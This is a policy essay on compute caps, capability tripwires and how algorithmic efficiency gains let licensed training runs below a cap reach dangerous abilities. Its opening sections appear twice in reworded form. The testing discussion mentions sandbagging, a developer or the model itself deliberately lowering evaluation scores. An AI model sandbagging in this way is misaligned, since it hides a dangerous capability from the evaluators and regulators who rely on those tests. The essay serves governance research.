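# When a permitted AI training run below the compute cap reaches a dangerous capability

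## The compute cap, the licence and the capability tripwire

Governments that want to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development can regulate how much computation goes into building a model or what the finished model can do. Several proposals do both. They forbid any training run above a fixed amount of computation, and they require a developer to stop when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own. The two rules usually restrict the same models, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But when training methods improve, a developer can stay within the computation limit and still produce a model with an ability that the second rule is meant to prevent.

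No international regime of this kind is in force as of early October 2026, so far as public reporting shows. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assessed five plans for a halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. All five were proposals, and two were their own. They remark that hardly any plan for a halt has enough detail to assess apart from the three older ones (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Superintelligence Strategy*).

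### What the cap counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, regardless of how fast the chips were. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law and AI by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. In practice they would take longer, because chips seldom reach their rated speed in training.

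Training means showing a model a large amount of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that its predictions improve. The long first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then make it more useful through post-training, which can include fine-tuning on specially chosen data or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They save copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test before the run ends.

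People already disagree about which of these stages should count towards a limit. The preamble to the EU Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data along with pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Those figures are from 2024 and may well understate current practice. Heim and Koessler also accept that post-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a cap that ignores it leaves out a stage that can add a lot of capability with relatively little compute.

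### A cap, a band and a tripwire

The compute cap is the amount of training computation above which a regime forbids all runs. For a run in the monitored band below the cap, a developer needs approval before starting and must accept inspection during the run. An approved run is called a licensed run. The capability tripwire is a stated ability that triggers a required response, such as a halt, once a model shows it.

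Proposed compute caps vary widely. Pistillo and colleagues record two proposals from 2023, one for a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and another that would bar development above 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By that estimate, the lower cap would have ruled out a run a twentieth the size of GPT-4's, while the higher cap would have allowed one nearly five times as large as GPT-4's.

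The main reason to have a cap as well as a tripwire is timing. A developer can calculate the computation for a run in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to set a budget. Outsiders can check the total from a data centre's records of chip-hours without seeing the developer's code. But nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and Heim and Koessler regard forecasts of them as highly unreliable. With a tripwire alone, a developer would discover that a model had a forbidden capability only after building it, when its parameters could already be stolen.

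A cap alone has the opposite weakness: it measures computation rather than risk. Computation correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A large run may turn out harmless, and a small one may turn out dangerous, particularly in biology.

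Problems with testing limit how reliable a tripwire can be. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. A developer, or conceivably the model itself, can deliberately lower the test results, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other post-training methods during the test to bring out the model's full abilities. An evaluator who skips that step may pass a checkpoint that crosses the tripwire a month later, after post-training that takes hardly any extra computation. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for defining compute thresholds as ready now, but say the technology for defining capability thresholds still needs significant effort.

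Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and that capability tests should then determine what the developer must do about them. Their argument supports the monitored band better than it supports the cap. They hold that a crude measure should carry light duties that a regulator can later lift, and that heavy duties should rest on better measures. A cap attaches the heaviest duty to compute, the cruder measure. A defender of the cap can answer that it has to work between states that do not trust each other, where being able to verify a measure may matter more than how good it is. Barnett and colleagues, who are considering a worldwide halt, treat compute as the main place to intervene.

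Experts show only mild support for compute thresholds and stronger support for capability thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists in the autumn of 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not all of them rated every statement.

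| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| A company should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and it cannot put adequate mitigations in place | 0.83 |
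| A company should pause if a model crosses a red line, an ability unacceptable whatever the mitigations | 1.27 |

Respondents disagreed most over whether any threshold should use training compute. Those from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute even to flag systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The survey had no statement about forbidding runs above a compute threshold, so its evidence on caps is indirect. Its figure for red lines is more relevant, because a tripwire that requires a halt is a red line in the survey's sense, and support for pausing at red lines was strong.

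### Effective compute

The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods or data have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability. Effective compute is the computation a run actually uses, multiplied by the gain since some reference date:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP when a certain dangerous ability would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce. Some years later, methods have become eight times as efficient. A developer now trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40 per cent below the cap. Its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ × 8 = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the ability requires. The cap holds an ability back only while the efficiency gain is smaller than the ability's original compute requirement divided by the cap. That ratio is four here, so the cap stopped working for this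 ability once efficiency had improved fourfold.

A treaty could set the cap in effective compute, indexed to a year as economists index prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues discuss this idea and point out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The result depends on what is measured, because a new method might greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given average prediction error but have a much smaller or larger effect on the compute needed to reach the tripwire capability. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now and leave it to companies, which have the data to estimate their own. They also mention that an accurate figure requires testing the trained model, so the cap would lose its main advantage, which is that inspectors can apply it before the run begins. This drawback seems to me to matter more in a treaty than in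 ordinary regulation.

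## The compute cap, the licence and the capability tripwire

Governments that want to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development can regulate how much computation goes into building a model or what the finished model can do. Several proposals do both. They forbid any training run above a fixed amount of computation and require a developer to stop when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own. The two rules usually restrict the same models, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But when training methods improve, a developer can stay within the computation limit and still produce a model with an ability that the second rule is meant to prevent.

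As far as public reporting shows, no international regime of this kind is in force as of early October 2026. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California assessed five plans for a halt, all of them proposals. Two were their own, and the three older ones were *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Barnett and his colleagues remark that hardly any other plans have enough detail to assess.

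### What the cap counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, regardless of how fast the chips were. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues), a law-journal article led by the Institute for Law and AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. In practice they would take longer, because chips seldom reach their rated speed in training.

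Training means showing a model a lot of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that its predictions improve. The long first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then make it more useful through post-training, which can include fine-tuning on specially chosen data or reinforcement learning from human feedback. During training, they save copies of the model called checkpoints, and an evaluator can test a checkpoint before the run is over.

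People already disagree about which of these stages should count towards a limit. The preamble to the EU Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data along with pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). These 2024 figures may well understate current practice. But Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a cap that ignores it can miss a large gain in capability from relatively little computation.

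### A cap, a band and a tripwire

The compute cap is the amount of training computation above which a regime forbids all runs. In a monitored band below the cap, a developer needs approval before starting a run and accepts inspection during it. A run with that approval is a licensed run. The capability tripwire is a stated ability that triggers a required response, such as a halt, once a model shows it.

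Proposed compute caps vary widely. Pistillo and colleagues cite one proposal from 2023 for a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and another from the same year that would bar development above 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cite an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that estimate, the lower cap would have ruled out any run using more than about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, while the higher cap would have allowed a run using nearly five times as much as GPT-4.

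The main reason to have both a cap and a tripwire is timing. A developer can calculate the computation for a run in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to set a budget. Outsiders can check the total from a data centre's records of chip-hours without seeing the developer's code. Capability, by contrast, can't be tested until the model exists, and Heim and Koessler regard forecasts of it as highly unreliable. With a tripwire alone, a developer would learn that a model had a forbidden capability only after training it, and by then its parameters could be stolen.

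A cap alone has the opposite weakness, because inspectors can count computation early but it is only an indirect measure of risk. Computation correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A large run may turn out to be harmless, and a small one may be dangerous, particularly in biology.

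Problems with testing limit how reliable a tripwire can be. Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. A developer, or conceivably the model itself, can deliberately lower the test score, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other post-training methods during the test, to bring out everything the model can do. An evaluator who skips that step may pass a checkpoint that crosses the tripwire a month later with hardly any extra computation. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds, but they think defining capability thresholds still needs significant work.

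Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and that capability tests should then settle what the developer must do about them. Their argument supports the monitored band better than it supports the cap. They hold that a crude measure should trigger light duties that a regulator can later lift, and that heavy duties should rest on better measures, but a cap attaches the heaviest duty to the crude measure. A defender of the cap can answer that it must work between states that do not trust each other, where a number that inspectors can check may be worth more than a better measure that they cannot. Barnett and colleagues, who consider a worldwide halt, do treat compute as the main place to intervene.

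Experts are lukewarm about compute thresholds and more favourable to capability thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement.

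| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| A company should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and it cannot put adequate mitigations in place | 0.83 |
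| A company should pause if a model crosses a red line, an ability unacceptable whatever the mitigations | 1.27 |

Respondents disagreed most over whether any threshold should use training compute. Those from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute even to flag systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The survey had no statement about forbidding runs above a compute threshold, so its evidence on compute caps is indirect. The figure for red lines is more relevant, because a tripwire that requires a halt is a red line in the survey's sense, and respondents strongly supported pausing at red lines.

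### Effective compute

The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods or data have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability. Effective compute is the computation a run actually uses, multiplied by the gain since some reference date:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain

As a hypothetical example, suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP when a certain dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce. Some years later, training methods have become eight times as efficient, and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40 per cent below the cap. The model's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ × 8 = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the ability needs. A cap prevents an ability only while the efficiency gain is smaller than the original compute requirement divided by the cap. Here that ratio is four, so the cap stopped working for this ability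 once methods had become four times as efficient.

An obvious fix is to set the cap in effective compute, indexed to a year as economists index prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues discuss the idea and point out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The amount of compute a new method saves depends on how performance is measured. The method might save a great deal in reaching a given average prediction error, but much less, or much more, in reaching the capability the tripwire covers. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now and leave it to companies, which have the data to estimate their own. Effective compute also cannot be calculated until the model is trained, because nobody can measure its performance earlier. A cap in effective compute would therefore lose the main advantage of a compute cap, which is that inspectors can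 apply it before the run begins.

### Ways under the cap and over the tripwire

Better algorithms are the most obvious way for a run below the cap to reach a dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler call them natural progress rather than circumvention, which is fair to the developer, but the model is just as dangerous either way. Better data works similarly, since well-chosen text can make up for having less of it.

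Other routes start from an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tried to quantify them in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A developer can train a new model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, and they recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in such ways. A developer can also train an older model further. Fine-tuning starts to make a statistically significant difference, of about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, and they would count it towards a threshold from 15 per cent upwards. Enlarging an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute.

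A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer or try many answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation at this stage usually replaces about a hundredfold increase in training computation. This complicates a tripwire because whether a model crosses it depends on how much computation the evaluator uses in the test. The model can also cross it after training has finished, when there is no run left to stop.

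All these estimates are rough, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because they come from experiments that other people designed for other purposes. They still cast some doubt on Heim and Koessler's view that a compute threshold is hard to get around. Heim and Koessler reason that less computation means less capability if the algorithm is held fixed, and they did not expect post-training improvements to let a model skip several generations of scaling. That may be good enough for a filter that regulators revise every few months, but a treaty cap has to last for years, and algorithms change in that time.

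### The cell in dispute

| | Tripwire not crossed | Tripwire crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Run under the cap** | The run continues under its licence | IN DISPUTE: the compute rule permits the run and the capability rule calls for a halt |
| **Run over the cap** | The cap forbids the run, even if the model would have been harmless | Both rules forbid the run |

Drafters can settle the disputed cell in four ways. Suppose a checkpoint from the licensed run in the example above, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵, has just shown the forbidden ability.

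If the rules are cumulative, a run must satisfy both the compute rule and the capability rule, so one that reaches a dangerous capability must stop even if it is below the compute cap. Having a licence doesn't change this, because the licence only covers compute.

With a compute gate, capability duties apply only to models above a compute threshold. If the threshold is at the bottom of the monitored band, the tripwire covers the example run, but if it is at the cap, the developer can continue training even though a checkpoint is dangerous. Serious capability testing is slow and expensive, and a gate spares the many small developers whose models almost certainly pose no such danger.

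A compute presumption is softer. It treats crossing the threshold as evidence of dangerous capability, which the developer can rebut, and an authority can still designate a model below the threshold. The EU Act works this way. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the European Commission can designate a model under 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities match those of models above that threshold. The law can then cover the example run, but only once an authority acts, and the run continues in the meantime.

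Recalibration means lowering the cap after evidence that less computation now suffices for a dangerous capability. The lower cap would not apply to the run in the example unless the drafters made it bind runs already under way. Used alone, recalibration can have the odd result of letting the run that proved the cap too high finish while blocking later runs of the same size. It works best alongside cumulative rules, which cover the current run.

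Lowering the cap also gets harder each time. Heim and Koessler note that lowering an ordinary threshold keeps it tied to the same level of ability, but also draws in more small developers and makes oversight costlier. The problem is worse with a cap, because training runs above it are illegal, not just subject to paperwork. Barnett and colleagues would like to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but concede that they might not be able to if algorithmic progress lowers compute requirements far enough. For this reason, one of their plans also bans research into better algorithms.

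### What to ask of any draft or law

A text that gives the tripwire precedence over the other rules may still not specify what has to stop. A pause order is an authority's instruction to stop a run or a class of runs until it permits them to resume. The order could cover only the run that reached the dangerous capability. But if a new training method produced that capability, every other licensed run using the method is heading toward it too. The owner of the stopped run also still has the dangerous checkpoint and can keep fine-tuning it or put it to use.

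Speed matters because training continues while officials deliberate. An order that takes a month to issue may arrive when the run is complete.

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed did not want companies alone to set thresholds (−1.43) and were mildly against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include academia, civil society and the people affected (1.08). But a broad panel that can set thresholds in advance may still fail to agree on whether to halt a particular run. Any regime therefore also needs a default on non-decision, the rule that applies when the deciding body does not act or cannot agree. If the run continues by default, a deadlock has the same effect as permission, but if it stops by default, anyone who can block a vote can hold up a competitor's run for as long as they like.

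## How fast better methods bring a capability under a fixed cap

How long a compute cap delays a capability depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and published estimates range from about 3 times a year to about 60 times a year. If a capability currently needs 100 times the compute the cap allows, the cap delays it by more than four years at the slowest rate and a little over one year at the fastest.

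### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers measure the gain from better methods by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much computation developers needed to reach it at different dates. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 a developer could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 1/44 of the computation. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

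Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) re-examined this estimate and found that the pace could vary about tenfold between an easy performance threshold and a difficult one. Early models can reach an easy threshold just by using more computation, which makes later improvements in method look small. A tripwire is a difficult threshold almost by definition, so an average rate may understate how fast the computation needed to reach it falls.

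The usual figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicts text in a few standard collections. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

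E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. The paper adds progress to this formula by letting each parameter and each piece of data count for more over time, at constant exponential rates estimated from the models. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates combine into one for computation. The compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.3), which later writers round to 3.

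Progress may not be steady at that average rate. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold (3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A regime that lowered its cap by a fixed percentage each year could fall well behind after one invention of that size.

One of the people who worked on the 2024 estimate has since criticised it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

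Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k log F + b

k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, efficiency improves by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

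This estimate depends heavily on k, which could be measured only in three generations of Meta's Llama models, twelve models in all. The yearly gain is a factor of 5 using k from the first generation, 4 from the second and 20 from the third, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Tracking the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable raises the central estimate to 9.

On their scale, frontier models have been improving by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With computation held constant, better methods would add around 0.3 units a year (0.1 to 0.5). So if a cap stopped training runs from growing but didn't restrict methods, models would still improve at roughly half the recent pace.

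The highest estimate comes from Scher, one of the three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who assessed the plans for a halt. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each capability level, Scher tracked the smallest training run that had reached it so far and fitted a line through these record lows over time. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold a year in an average that he weighted subjectively.

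These figures are noisy. At one capability level, a line fitted to six models implies a gain of about 30,000 times a year. A commenter objected that the result depended heavily on two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, so Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average dropped to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, which makes the median more trustworthy. His forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The commenter still thought the method unreliable but forecast a fairly similar rate for one capability level, with the compute needed falling about 13-fold by September 2026.

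Other figures are nearer the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a factor of about 4 a year, and an estimate of about 3 from a study of the falling price of using models. The Epoch AI essay gives a factor of about 10 a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

### First arrival and later imitation

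The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training. Scher's scores include whatever a model gained from post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out the computation post-training used. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from using more computation after training.

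A more important difference is between reaching an ability for the first time and reproducing it later. Scher measures reproduction, which he calls catch-up. A later developer knows that the ability is possible and may know roughly how the first developer reached it. It can also use the first model as the teacher in knowledge distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. That 3 per cent leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. For this reason, the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues excludes models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them because real developers will use whatever models exist.

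Which rate matters for a treaty depends on whether any model already has the dangerous ability. If none does when the cap takes effect, the lower estimates, a factor of about 3 to 10 a year, are the better guide, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability but does not get a developer past the best model available. Once one model has the ability, and others can obtain the model or its outputs, Scher's estimate of a factor of 16 to 60 a year becomes more relevant.

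This also affects what a pause order should cover. If the order stops a licensed run but leaves the developer free to use the checkpoint, the developer can distil smaller models from it. Models below the monitored band may then gain the ability much sooner than if the authority had also locked the checkpoint away.

### How long a cap lasts

If the gain grows at a steady rate, the life of a cap is:

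years = log(compute requirement ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the table shows how many years it takes for the capability to fit under the cap. It also shows how far a regime would have to lower the cap to keep permitted models at today's level of capability.

| Yearly gain | Years until the ability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap needed after one year | Cap needed after two years | Yearly cut |
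|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 67% |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 83% |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 94% |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 98% |

Any other hundredfold drop in the compute required takes the same number of years, so the second column also shows how long it will be until a developer can do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²², so at that point a developer could match the abilities of today's largest permitted model without needing approval.

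Such a run would also be hard to find. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days and around a million dollars to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, for roughly ten thousand dollars.

Cheaper hardware makes this worse, though it doesn't change the FLOP count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, that makes a given ability about 3.9 times cheaper to train each year. The paper concludes that inspectors will have to monitor a growing share of the world's computation, or start with a large one.

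A fixed cap loses some of its force before the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined a gap of one to two years between its proposal and entry into force. If methods become 3 times more efficient each year, a training run at the limit negotiators picked at the start could by then achieve what would have taken 3 to 9 times as much compute when they picked it. At 16 times a year, the factor would be 16 to 256. Negotiators would do better to set the limit for the date of entry into force, or to write a reduction for the delay into the treaty.

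Recalibrating the cap helps even when the regime underestimates how fast methods improve. Suppose it cuts the cap to a third each year, but methods improve sixfold. The effective compute allowed under the cap then doubles each year, so a hundredfold margin lasts 6.6 years instead of the 2.6 it would last under a fixed cap. If methods improve 16-fold a year, the same schedule extends the margin from 1.7 years to about 2.8. But no schedule of this kind works well across the whole range in the table, because a cut that matches the highest estimate would forbid many harmless runs if the lowest is right.

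### Whether the gains continue under a cap

These calculations assume that the past trend continues when training runs stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. Even after adding estimates from the literature for other improvements, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, while the 2024 estimate implies about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

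Their explanation is that some inventions help more in larger runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, the total gain since 2012 came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

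Developers working under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP already get the large gains from both changes, because the cap is a hundred million times higher than 10¹⁶ FLOP. Even if runs near 10¹⁶ FLOP benefit little from better methods, that does not make the cap safe.

The result does cast doubt on the future rate. If the value of transformers grows with scale, then some of the measured yearly progress came from bigger budgets rather than new ideas, and a cap would stop that part. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use one further improvement. Compared with LSTMs, the series gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, its advantage stays at twofold. A treaty signed now would start from transformers, so the second comparison is closer to its situation. Even at their full historical rate of 2.1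 times a year, the cap in the example would last about 6.2 years.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 budgets are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, a step the Epoch AI essay calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also did not run experiments on data quality or post-training. The Epoch AI essay attributes much of the recent gain to better data, and observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scale.

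The same essay makes a more direct comparison, between two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI derives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, and the newer model may have learned from a larger one. Still, it is closer than the other estimates to conditions under a cap, because it holds compute fixed. At 2 to 5 times a year, a hundredfold margin lasts between 2.9 and 6.6 years.

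A regime could also try to slow the trend by restricting research into better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked whether a compute cap alone would do this. He catalogued 36 improvements used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation researchers needed to develop each one. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody could use more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or more than eight H100 chips at a time. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

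If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a couple of changes account for most of the gain, the half of the improvements that survives could hold much more or much less than half of the progress. They also point out that an idea that helps a lot at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers under a cap might have a good idea and not recognize it. They therefore expect limits on computation to slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially.

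An outright ban on research, which MIRI proposes, could do more. If it worked perfectly, methods would stop getting more efficient, and the cap would keep limiting capability as much as it did on the day of the ban. If it only slowed the efficiency gain from 6 times a year to 2, the hundredfold margin would last 6.6 years instead of 2.6. No such ban has existed, so there is no record of how well one works. MIRI describes its draft as a gamble that existing methods cannot produce superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP, and that illicit research will not make it possible with 10²².

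### Models near the cap

Several well-known models are already close to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. All four in this table are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, and all four are below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. The compute figures are estimates from Scher and MIRI.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with a cap of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.8 × 10²³ | about a fifth below |
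| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 times above |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times above |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times above |

The Qwen model is an example of this erosion. Scher compared it with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which the same Chinese developer had released about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model performed better with around a tenth of the training computation. The older run used well over 10²⁴ FLOP and the newer one used less than that, so under a cap of that size, this level of ability went from forbidden to permitted in less than eight months. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer model reasons at length before answering and so costs more to run despite being smaller.

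DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and training it would need a fourfold gain in efficiency to fit under the 10²⁴ cap. That takes about 15 months if efficiency triples each year, and about 9 months if it grows sixfold. On either estimate, a developer using up-to-date methods could have trained a model as capable as R1 under the cap by the middle of 2026.

For the newer open-weight models of 2026, the available comparisons mostly measure how many months they lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI earlier measured an average lag of three months on its general capability index, and puts it at four months since January 2026. Public benchmarks may overstate the open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

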